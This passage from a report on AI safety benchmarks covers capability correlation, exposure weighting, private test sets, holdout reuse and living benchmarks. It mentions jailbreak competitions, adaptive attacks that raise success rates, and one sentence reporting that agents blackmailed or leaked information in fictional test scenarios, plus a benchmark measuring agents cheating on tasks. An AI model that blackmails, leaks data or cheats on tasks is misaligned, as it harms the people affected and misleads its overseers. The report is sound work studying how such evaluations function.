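The table shows some of the results. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

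| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knows everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
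| WMDP, biology | lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. The models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, so the figures reflect the models of early 2024.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, they are safer in that respect. But the correlation undermines the claim that a developer's safety work caused the improvement. One would expect a dangerous-capability test to correlate strongly with capability. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) limit their argument to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and exclude tests that check whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

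The post also reports that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than among the stronger ones tested. A benchmark can thus start out measuring something separate from capability and become obsolete as models improve, because it turns into another capability test.

One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, shash42, objected that the correlations describe past progress more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusually strong safeguards. adamk largely agreed, writing that the authors did not expect the same correlations to hold for future models. He defended the method as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist as models grow.

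Later tests support the caution. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents are inclined to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general ability. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA and found that more capable models completed more ordinary agent tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between capability and good behavior). With 40 models instead of 21, the −0.44 correlation weakened to −0.16. Adding models also raised the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks from 0.08 to 0.34.

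The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of models. On R-Judge, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model labeled correctly. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation almost vanished (−0.03) after the team removed the average for each model and each language. This is evidence that a model is not safer in a language simply because it performs better in it. The safetywashing argument is about differences between models, which this adjustment removes, so the result doesn't refute it.

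Together, these results make it unwise to label a benchmark permanently as a measure of safety or of capability. The correlation needs recalculating for current models and for the metric people quote.

### From test failures to real exposure

A benchmark's mix of items can also stop resembling what people ask. Most refusal tests include each kind of harmful request in proportions that the builders chose, whereas some kinds are hundreds of times more common than others in real use. Yu and colleagues propose weighting the failures accordingly:

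exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. One published example combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-BENCH 2024 with prevalence in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Two of its four printed results do not follow from the formula. The correct values are about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, which reverses the order of these categories.

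| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Exposure per 100,000 queries | Printed value per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 | 120 |

Even after the correction, the refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, while exposure to sexual content is about 800 times exposure to self-harm content. A test can also go out of date while every score stays the same. If requests about violence became twice as common, exposure to violent content would double with no change in the refusal rate.

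The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts in the same category. Builders often write test prompts to be difficult, so the true exposure may be lower. Prevalence can also depend on the model, since people may ask for harmful help more often once they learn that a model provides it.

The most serious omission is severity, since the formula gives every failure the same weight. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

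Ranking by exposure can understate the danger of rare, catastrophic requests. Suppose one query in ten million seeks serious help with a biological weapon and the model refuses 90% of them. The model then helps with one in 100 million queries, an exposure about 900,000 times lower than the figure for sexual content. This category would rank last, although helping once could do more harm than all the other failures combined. A random sample of a million conversations would also have about a 90% chance of containing no such request. The estimated prevalence, and therefore the exposure, would then be zero even for a model that always helped.

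Yu and colleagues do include severity in a separate estimate of legal costs from copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of relevant queries (1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591, and get roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized service. They can include severity because courts have awarded damages for copyright violations, but no comparable record exists for catastrophes that have never happened.

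Accounting for exposure also mixes a model's behavior with its popularity. In another example, about teenagers seeking help after a suicide attempt, Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The difference comes from the assumption that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these users and Claude 3%. Such an estimate can help a regulator decide where to act first, but it doesn't show which model is safer.

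### Recognizing and retiring an obsolete benchmark

Owners who retire a test only when it is saturated will miss obsolescence, because an obsolete test can keep separating models indefinitely. To detect it, they need to compare the test's scores with something outside the test.

The most direct check is to run the same models on the old test and in the setting where people now use them. If two models' order reverses by a large margin, or models that tied on the old test differ as widely in the new setting as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B do, that is a strong sign that the old score no longer supports decisions about the new setting. Correlations across models are less reliable when few models are tested. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was only 0.02 across 18 models. Even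 with 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

Another warning is that a benchmark's correlation with capability rises from one generation of models to the next, as with TruthfulQA. Real incidents or new laws that fit none of the test's categories are also a warning. *AIR-BENCH Live*, for instance, added 21 risk categories from recent regulations, including the theft of a model's weights. Benchmark owners can also check which items produce the differences in total score, and whether those items still concern the danger named in the benchmark's description.

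Published guidance covers when to review a benchmark better than when to retire it. Ren and colleagues recommend that the relevance of safety benchmarks and their links with capability be "regularly reassessed" as developers adopt new training techniques, but they set no threshold for withdrawing a test. Yu and colleagues recommend treating benchmarks as evolving instruments and recording the exact versions of models, prompts and judges, which would let an owner rescore old results when the conclusion changes.

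A benchmark's owner could publish a retirement rule with it. The rule would name the conclusion the benchmark supports, the outside comparison that will test that conclusion, and the result that would end the benchmark's use. It can apply to one use at a time, because a chat refusal test that no longer supports claims about agents may still be valid for a chatbot without tools.

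## Private test sets

Contamination can begin the day a benchmark's items appear online, and a rule for retiring obsolete tests does not address it. The usual protection is a private test set. The holder keeps the items from developers and the public, runs the test, and publishes only summary scores.

### Who holds the items

MLCommons, a non-profit with academics and companies on its board, holds the hidden prompts for the AILuminate safety benchmark. Gray Swan, a testing company, holds the test items for its own benchmarks. Neither organization can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side".

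Developers also build private tests for their own models. Cisco built one for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Such a test protects against contamination only if the staff who hold the test items keep them from the staff who train the models, and outsiders can't check this.

Governments can also keep test items private. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests volunteered models in a closed environment on data their developers have not seen. Its first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it is not yet an AI safety benchmark.

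### How information leaks without publication

To test a model that only its developer can run, the holder of a private test set has to send the items to the developer's servers. The developer could store them and train on them later. Refusal tests are especially vulnerable because the developer already knows that the right response to a harmful request is to decline it, whereas someone would still have to work out the answers to a multiple-choice test.

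The holder can avoid this leak for openly available models by running them on its own computers. For other models, the holder can ask the developer to promise not to keep the prompts, but that promise is hard to verify. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a technical alternative, a pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. A double-blind evaluation is meant to hide the items from the developer and the model's internals from the benchmark's owner.

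Practice items can also leak information about the hidden items. Test holders release them to show developers what the test covers, and often take them from the same source as the hidden items. Training on the practice set may therefore raise a model's score on the hidden items without making the model safer in general.

Finally, developers can learn about the test items from the scores. One score reveals very little, but a developer who sees hundreds can use them to fit a model to the test.

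### How many times a test can be reused

Suppose a holder tests *k* models on *n* items, and the developers finished all the models before anyone saw a score. The error in a score is its distance from the model's true pass rate on the much larger pool from which the items came. For one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than ε to 2exp(−2ε²*n*). Adding up this chance for all *k* models gives the bound that Blum and Hardt (2015) use in *The Ladder*:

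P(any error exceeds ε) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*)

If the holder accepts a small probability *d* that the guarantee fails, solving for ε gives

largest error ≤ √( ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

With 100 models, 1,000 items and *d* = 0.05, there is a 95% probability that every score is within about 6.4 percentage points of the true rate. The margin is 4.3 points for a single model and 8.0 points for 10,000 models. It grows slowly because *k*, the number of models, appears only inside a logarithm.

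This guarantee requires the models to be independent of the items. A developer breaks that condition by changing a model and keeping the change if the score rises. Some changes raise the score because they improve the model, and others because they happen to suit these items. The developer keeps both kinds, so the score gradually rises above the true rate.

Blum and Hardt give an extreme example, an attack on a test whose answers are all yes or no. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then answers each item the way most of the kept sets do. The table shows the expected result on 1,000 items. On new items, the combined answers would be right only 50% of the time.

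| Submissions scored | Error bound for models fixed in advance | Expected score of the combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 71% |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 96% |

No developer would build a language model this way, but choosing among many training runs by their scores on the same items gradually has a similar effect.

The damage from reusing a private test set can be small in practice. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle used 3,600 items for the scores that teams saw during the contest and 8,400 for the final ranking. The leading submissions' visible scores were not inflated, and the differences between scores on the two sets were small enough to be due to chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse does little harm when people check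 only whether a new version clearly beats their previous best.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a guarantee can survive repeated testing if the developer learns little from the results. If everything the developer has learned fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* models that the developer could have ended up with. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives a bound for the final model:

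error ≤ √( (*b* ln 2 + ln(2/*d*)) / (2*n*) )

If the holder of a 1,000-item test set gives out 100 yes-or-no answers, the error can be up to 19 points. A hundred scores reported to a tenth of a point carry almost 1,000 bits, which raises the bound to 59 points, too high to be useful. These are worst cases, but they show why a holder should consider how precisely it reports scores as well as how often.

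Dwork and colleagues use related reasoning in a method called the reusable holdout. On a benchmark, the developer would measure a model on practice items, and the holder would compare the result with the model's score on the hidden items. If the two scores are close, the developer is told only that, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items. If they are far apart, the developer receives the hidden-item score with random noise added. With n hidden items, the number of safe checks can grow exponentially in n, provided that the number of checks that find the scores far apart grows no faster than n².

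Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. If the margin is 1 point and the best score so far is 80%, a new version that scores 80.6% still appears as 80%. One that scores 81.4% appears as 81%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. With this margin, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many versions the developer submits.

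The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the random-answer attack grows with the square root of *k*/*n*. A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the best one.

A participant with several accounts can get around part of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the cube of the desired precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many items.

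The Ladder has a more basic drawback for safety testing because it tracks only the best result so far. If a new model refuses fewer harmful requests than its predecessor, the display still shows the predecessor's score, hiding a decline that a regulator needs to see when deciding on a release. A holder could use the Ladder while a developer is improving a model, then test the finished model once on items that have never produced feedback, as Kaggle does for its final ranking.

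### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate tests chatbots on 12 categories of harmful request, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. The first full version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and has reserve prompts that it can rotate in to check for overfitting.

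If nobody has tuned a system on the practice prompts, its scores on the practice and private sets should differ only by chance. For a system that passes 95% of each set, the standard error of the gap is about 0.28 percentage points if the prompts are independent, so a practice score more than about 0.6 points higher would suggest tuning. Ghosh and colleagues leave all results out of their paper because MLCommons may update them when problems arise, so the paper does not show whether such gaps exist.

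The check would miss narrow training that raises both scores together. This could happen because the companies that wrote the prompts could produce several variants of one original, and a random draw can put some variants in each set. Detecting such training would require prompts from a different source.

MLCommons keeps its judge secret too. The judge combines the verdicts of several language models, and a developer with a copy could use it to block every response it marks as unsafe. The developer's system would then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the judge, and Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge the largest source of error.

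AILuminate's judge is designed to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it often flags safe ones. Most of the benchmark's grades compare a system with reference systems scored by the same judge, which offsets much of this bias. The top grade instead uses a fixed limit, under which the judge can flag at most 0.1% of responses as unsafe, or 12 in 12,000. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe responses, even a perfectly safe system would miss that grade.

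MLCommons also has rules to address some problems that keeping the test set private can't prevent. If a developer advertises a result, the system on sale must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Developers must also label results from old versions of the benchmark as obsolete. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban.

### Gray Swan's private benchmarks

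Gray Swan keeps the items in its 17 benchmarks private so that they stay out of training data. It has tested 54 models on its chemical and biological misuse benchmarks. Another benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so the test still separates recent models.

Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions. It has held 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. The competitions supply attacks that its own staff might not have invented. However, participants know which of their attacks worked and can use them elsewhere, so Gray Swan cannot keep the techniques secret, even if it hides which attacks it selected for a benchmark.

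Gray Swan also scores a system that carries its own name, a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", alongside other companies' models. It publishes an independence policy and invites error reports, but outsiders can't check the test items for errors.

### Comparing old items with new ones

The best-known comparison of public and unpublished test items uses school arithmetic. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 problems that researchers at the data company Scale AI built in 2024 to match GSM8K, a public set from 2021. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the team matched the two sets on difficulty, including the number of steps in each solution.

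Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, or 13 points in the first version of the paper. With sets of this size and scores near 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized the problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so their public scores had not been misleading.

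GSM1k is better evidence of contamination than the guardrail study because its new arithmetic problems closely resemble the old ones. However, it is only indirect evidence about safety benchmarks. The gap could be larger for refusal tests, since developers have much more reason to train on harmful requests than on a particular set of arithmetic problems.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows that a test can be hidden from the public but not from a developer that benefits from a high score. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems unpublished. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

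Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and acknowledged that it should have been more open about the arrangement, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. That result doesn't prove that contamination had raised the earlier score, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems.

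Epoch AI also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A set this small can reveal only large differences in scores. If a model solves about 25% of 250 accessible problems, its score on the other 50 must differ by about 13 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant.

### The US government's classified tests

David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. In 2026 the US government began building tests that nobody outside the government could train on.

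*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass a threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

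The government has kept its AI review framework secret, as well as the test items. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on a preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

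The government released 132 pages of records after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued. The records revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

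The classified tests may already affect which models reach the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 6, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The public can't tell whether test scores influenced those decisions.

To protect against contamination, a benchmark has to keep its test items secret, but it can publish its rules. MLCommons, for example, publishes AILuminate's categories, scoring formula and grade boundaries while hiding the official prompts. Knowing the threshold for a hacking test would not give a model the skill to pass it. The government may have separate security reasons for secrecy, since a detailed description of the tasks could reveal which attacks it worries about.

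If the government tells developers only whether a model passed the threshold, each test reveals at most one bit of information. But the order also lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and detailed feedback would reveal more.

### Checking items that nobody can see

The main objection to private test sets is that outsiders cannot find their errors. Because OpenAI could examine the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it was able to discover that some checks reject correct solutions. A similar fault in a secret test could distort scores for years. A developer also cannot contest a bad score unless the holder reveals the items the model failed, which would make those items no longer private.

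Releasing a sample of the test items lets outsiders estimate how many items are faulty. Suppose reviewers found faults in 60 of AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts. If those prompts were drawn at random from the whole pool, about 3.9% to 6.4% of the pool is likely to be faulty. Anyone using the official scores could then allow for that rate of faults, although only MLCommons could find and remove the faulty official prompts. The sample would not reveal errors in the secret judge.

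Auditors can check both the items and the judge if the test's holder gives them access. They could publish the share of faulty items and how often the judge agrees with people, without revealing any prompts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends a version of this for the classified tests. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

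The proposal would use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centers would be less independent of the government than of developers, because they work under contract for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

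A holder can also publish the items after it stops using them, so that anyone can check the old scores. Scale AI promised to release GSM1k once the best open models scored above 95% or a set date had passed. Expecting that check gives the holder a reason to be careful, but the check comes too late for decisions people have already made. Some items can never become public, such as working attacks on software still in use or questions that would help someone build a weapon.

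### What secrecy can and cannot repair

A private test set is most useful against direct contamination, and only while its holder controls both the items and the feedback. It allows a fairer comparison between a developer that trained on a public benchmark and one that did not. If the public and private items are closely matched, the gap between a model's two scores also shows how much the public score overstates its ability.

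Even when a test set is private, models can improve until they pass every item, and the four private benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied showed no clear advantage over public ones. Models can also still recognize a staged scenario, and old items can become irrelevant when the danger changes.

Secret prompts can also be too easy. AILuminate's prompts imitate users who ask for harmful help directly or know a few simple tricks, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker would succeed much more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval let a program adjust its prompts to the model under test, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A chatbot could therefore earn a good grade on 12,000 prompts that its developer has never seen and still give harmful help to an attacker who tries a few variations.

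## Living benchmarks

The owner of a living benchmark keeps replacing or extending its content, because test items can become too easy or irrelevant even when they are kept secret. The owner can update the items, the jailbreak wrappers around them, the risk categories or the judge, and each update addresses a different problem.

| Part renewed | Problem it treats | Problem that can remain |
|---|---|---|
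| Items | contamination, and saturation if the new items are harder | the new items may cover the same outdated dangers |
| Jailbreak wrappers | saturation caused by training against known jailbreaks | the requests inside the wrappers may be too few or too familiar |
| Risk categories | obsolescence, when new kinds of danger appear | the setting may be out of date, such as chat without tools |
| Judge | scoring errors and outdated ideas of a safe response | models may already have trained on the prompts |

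None of these renewals does much about evaluation awareness, because a new scenario can still look staged.

### Dynabench and LiveBench

*Dynabench* (2021), a web platform for testing language models, was an early attempt at a benchmark that keeps changing. People write items to defeat one of the best current models, and researchers use the results to build stronger models, which the next round can use as opponents. Because people look for items that the current model gets wrong, scores start well below the maximum, but the items also make that model look worse than its rivals. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra has the same bias because it uses prompts written to defeat earlier GPT models.

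Not all early users of Dynabench adopted its central idea. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a Stanford team that collected sentences for a test of sentiment analysis, and a team from Facebook AI and the University of Maryland that began collecting quiz questions. The owners of another task used the platform's leaderboard and evaluation service but had not yet collected data there, so for them Dynabench worked like an ordinary leaderboard. MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, later took over the platform.

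Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation, and they recommend refreshing benchmarks periodically. They base both points on reasoning rather than their data from 60 benchmarks, because they treated each benchmark's properties as fixed and did not record when its owner refreshed the items.

LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, June 2024) replaces its questions on a schedule. The paper describes 18 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and data analysis. Many questions come from recent competitions, news articles and research papers, and a program scores the answers without a judge model. The team aims for the best models to answer 30% to 70% of the questions in each task correctly. Each month, it plans to replace about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks. It publishes the new questions a month later, so about a sixth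 of the test is always private.

Even on this schedule, some contamination is possible. Suppose the team always replaces the oldest sixth. A model whose training data ends three months before the test could have seen at most two of the six batches. If its true pass rate is 60% and it has learned every answer in those batches, it would score 73%, whereas it could score 100% on a fixed public test.

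Updates came more slowly than planned. A version of the paper that includes models from November 2024 reports only two updates since June. The first added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. White and colleagues report that the models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions, and that average scores fell by about 1.2%. But each version shared at least 86% of its questions with the one before, so the ranking could hardly have changed much, and the result does not show what would happen if all the questions were replaced.

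By December 2025, LiveBench had 21 tasks and results for 58 models. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined all 190 pairs among its top 20 models and called a lead fragile if it failed any of three checks:

- The lead is large enough compared with how much it varies from task to task.
- The leading model wins more than 60% of the tasks.
- The order survives the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

On LiveBench, 44% of the leads were fragile, compared with 39% on a version of MMLU, which has fixed questions. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards date from different times and contain different models, but it shows no obvious advantage for LiveBench's refreshed questions.

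LiveBench's maintainers overhauled the benchmark around the end of 2025. In the results that followed, reported in AIgazine's *Claude 4.5 Opus Tops LiveBench Rankings with 76.20 Global Score*, the best model scored 76.20 and the fifth-best scored 73.82. With 1,000 questions, that 2.4-point gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. New questions had kept the best score well below 100% for a year and a half, but the leading models were still hard to tell apart.

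### How AIR-BENCH Live finds new risks

LiveBench tests general abilities. *AIR-BENCH Live*, from July 2026, applies the same idea to refusal tests and also renews the risk categories. Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, took its 314 categories from the laws and company policies of its time. The new version updates them in five steps, mostly with OpenAI's models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini:

1. A program searches 16 government and policy sources, including the US Congress, the EU's AI Office and China's internet regulator. A model extracts passages that may describe a risk and translates them into English.
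2. A keyword filter removes passages about committees, budgets and other procedures. A model then checks that each remaining passage describes a harm that a prompt could test, and people review the results.
3. A model splits each passage into separate risks and places them in a tree with four levels, from broad areas down to narrow categories. It matches each risk to an existing narrow category or proposes a new one. Another model looks for duplicates across the whole tree, and people review the proposals.
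4. For each category, old or new, GPT-5.4-mini writes eight prompts in the style of randomly chosen personas. GPT-5.4 criticizes them, for example for unclear intent or unnatural wording, and the smaller model rewrites them once or twice. A person can choose the best five, or the program keeps the first five.
5. A model adds a jailbreak wrapper to the prompts, currently of only one kind. Another model translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

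The owner can skip human review in the last two steps, so an unattended run may produce prompts that nobody has read. People are still supposed to approve the categories.

The first run added 21 categories, bringing the total to 335. The new ones cover risks such as autonomous cyberattacks, faked media in elections and violations of children's privacy. They draw on 31 passages, 17 from the United States and six from China. Ten of the passages come from a single NIST document, which gives voluntary guidance.

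The system can only add narrow categories under existing headings, so people have to make larger changes to the category tree by hand. It searches only government sources, although the 2024 version also used company policies. It tests new dangers in chat without tools, even autonomous cyberattacks, so adding categories solves only part of the obsolescence problem.

### Whether the new prompts restored the signal

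*AIR-BENCH Live* compares the old and new English prompts on 14 models, using the same judge. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0.

| Model | Score, 2024 prompts | Score, new prompts | Rank, 2024 prompts | Rank, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1= | 1= |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1= | 1= |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 3 | 3 |
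| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 4 | 9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 7 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | 13 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 14 | 14 |

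The average score fell by 0.06, so the new prompts are somewhat harder. The order changed too. With *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* as the number of models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 90, which gives a correlation of 0.80 for the 14 models. Without the two models at 1.00, it falls to 0.69.

Those two models did not move, because their providers' filters blocked the new prompts as well as the old ones.

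Some of the other 12 models moved a long way. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from the middle of the table to near the bottom, away from models it had nearly tied with. Kimi K2's score fell almost as much, but that put it close to other models, and five now score between 0.61 and 0.65. Each new score comes from 670 prompts, so a gap between two models in this range must be about 0.05 to be statistically significant. If a gap of at least 0.06 counts as a clear difference, the old prompts separate 51 of the 66 pairs and the new ones separate 49. The new prompts therefore made the test harder and changed the order of the models without separating more pairs.

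The new ranking could still be more accurate. Kimi K2's developer may have trained it on prompts similar to the public ones from 2024, in which case the old score was too high. But the new prompts also differ in wording and in the risks they cover, so, as in the guardrail study, contamination is not the only possible explanation.

### Other renewed safety benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found with their "renewable" benchmark that harder prompts do not necessarily separate models better. Their refreshed prompts succeeded far more often than HarmBench's fixed ones, but the number of model pairs clearly separated depended on how the team chose the prompts.

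| Prompts | Average attack success | Pairs clearly separated, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed | 18.4% | 34 |
| WildJailbreaks, another fixed set | 63.2% | 39 |
| Refreshed, chosen for highest success | 81.8% | 32 |
| Refreshed, balanced across requests | 73.3% | 38 |
| Refreshed, chosen at random | 53.1% | 39 |

A prompt that succeeds against every model is as useless for comparing them as one that every model refuses. The prompt set with the highest success rate distinguished fewer pairs of models than the old HarmBench prompts did. A benchmark owner who judges a refresh only by how far scores fall could make the benchmark worse for comparing models.

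An owner can also keep the good items and replace the rest. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) does this for tests of models that process images as well as text. A group of AI agents replaced the worst 20% or 50% of the items in existing benchmarks, leaving out multiple-choice questions. When the agents replaced half the items, all the paper's measures of benchmark quality improved. This is evidence that a single refresh can help, but not that repeated refreshes would keep a benchmark useful for years.

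### New attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan has the longest record of repeatedly renewing its benchmarks. Its private benchmarks use attacks from 19 public competitions, in which participants attack models without knowing which ones they are. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes.

After two years of competitions, attack success rates still differ widely between models. In the November 2026 competition, an attempt was 38 times as likely to succeed against the weakest model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, as against the strongest, GPT-6.1 Terra. That competition produced 157,308 successful attacks in 12 days, far more than a benchmark needs.

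Most of these attacks, however, are probably poor tests of the leading models. If participants spread their attempts evenly across the models, they would have broken the weakest model 38 times for each time they broke the strongest. A random sample of successful attacks would then be mostly attacks that worked on weaker models, and the best models might resist nearly all of them. To keep a benchmark difficult, its owner has to look for the rare attacks that work on strong models, or try each attack on several models before including it.

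Competition results are hard to compare over time. A later competition may attract more skilled people, set different goals or offer larger prizes. If the attackers' average success rate falls from one competition to the next, the models may have become safer or the attackers may have been less skilled. Comparisons between models within one competition are more reliable because all the models face the same pool of attackers.

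### When the test changes and the model does not

The main drawback of renewing a benchmark is that scores from different versions are no longer directly comparable. Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on the 2024 prompts and 0.62 on the new ones, although the model and the judge were the same. Anyone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the developer had weakened the model's safeguards.

The same effect can hide real progress. Suppose a successor to Kimi K2 scores 0.70 on the new prompts. Compared with Kimi K2's published 0.81, this looks like a fall of 0.11. The apparent change has two parts:

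apparent change = (new model − old model, both on the new test) + (new test − old test, both with the old model)

The model's improvement accounts for 0.70 − 0.62 = +0.08, and the effect of changing the test is 0.62 − 0.81 = −0.19. To separate the two effects, someone has to run the old model on the new test or the new model on the old one.

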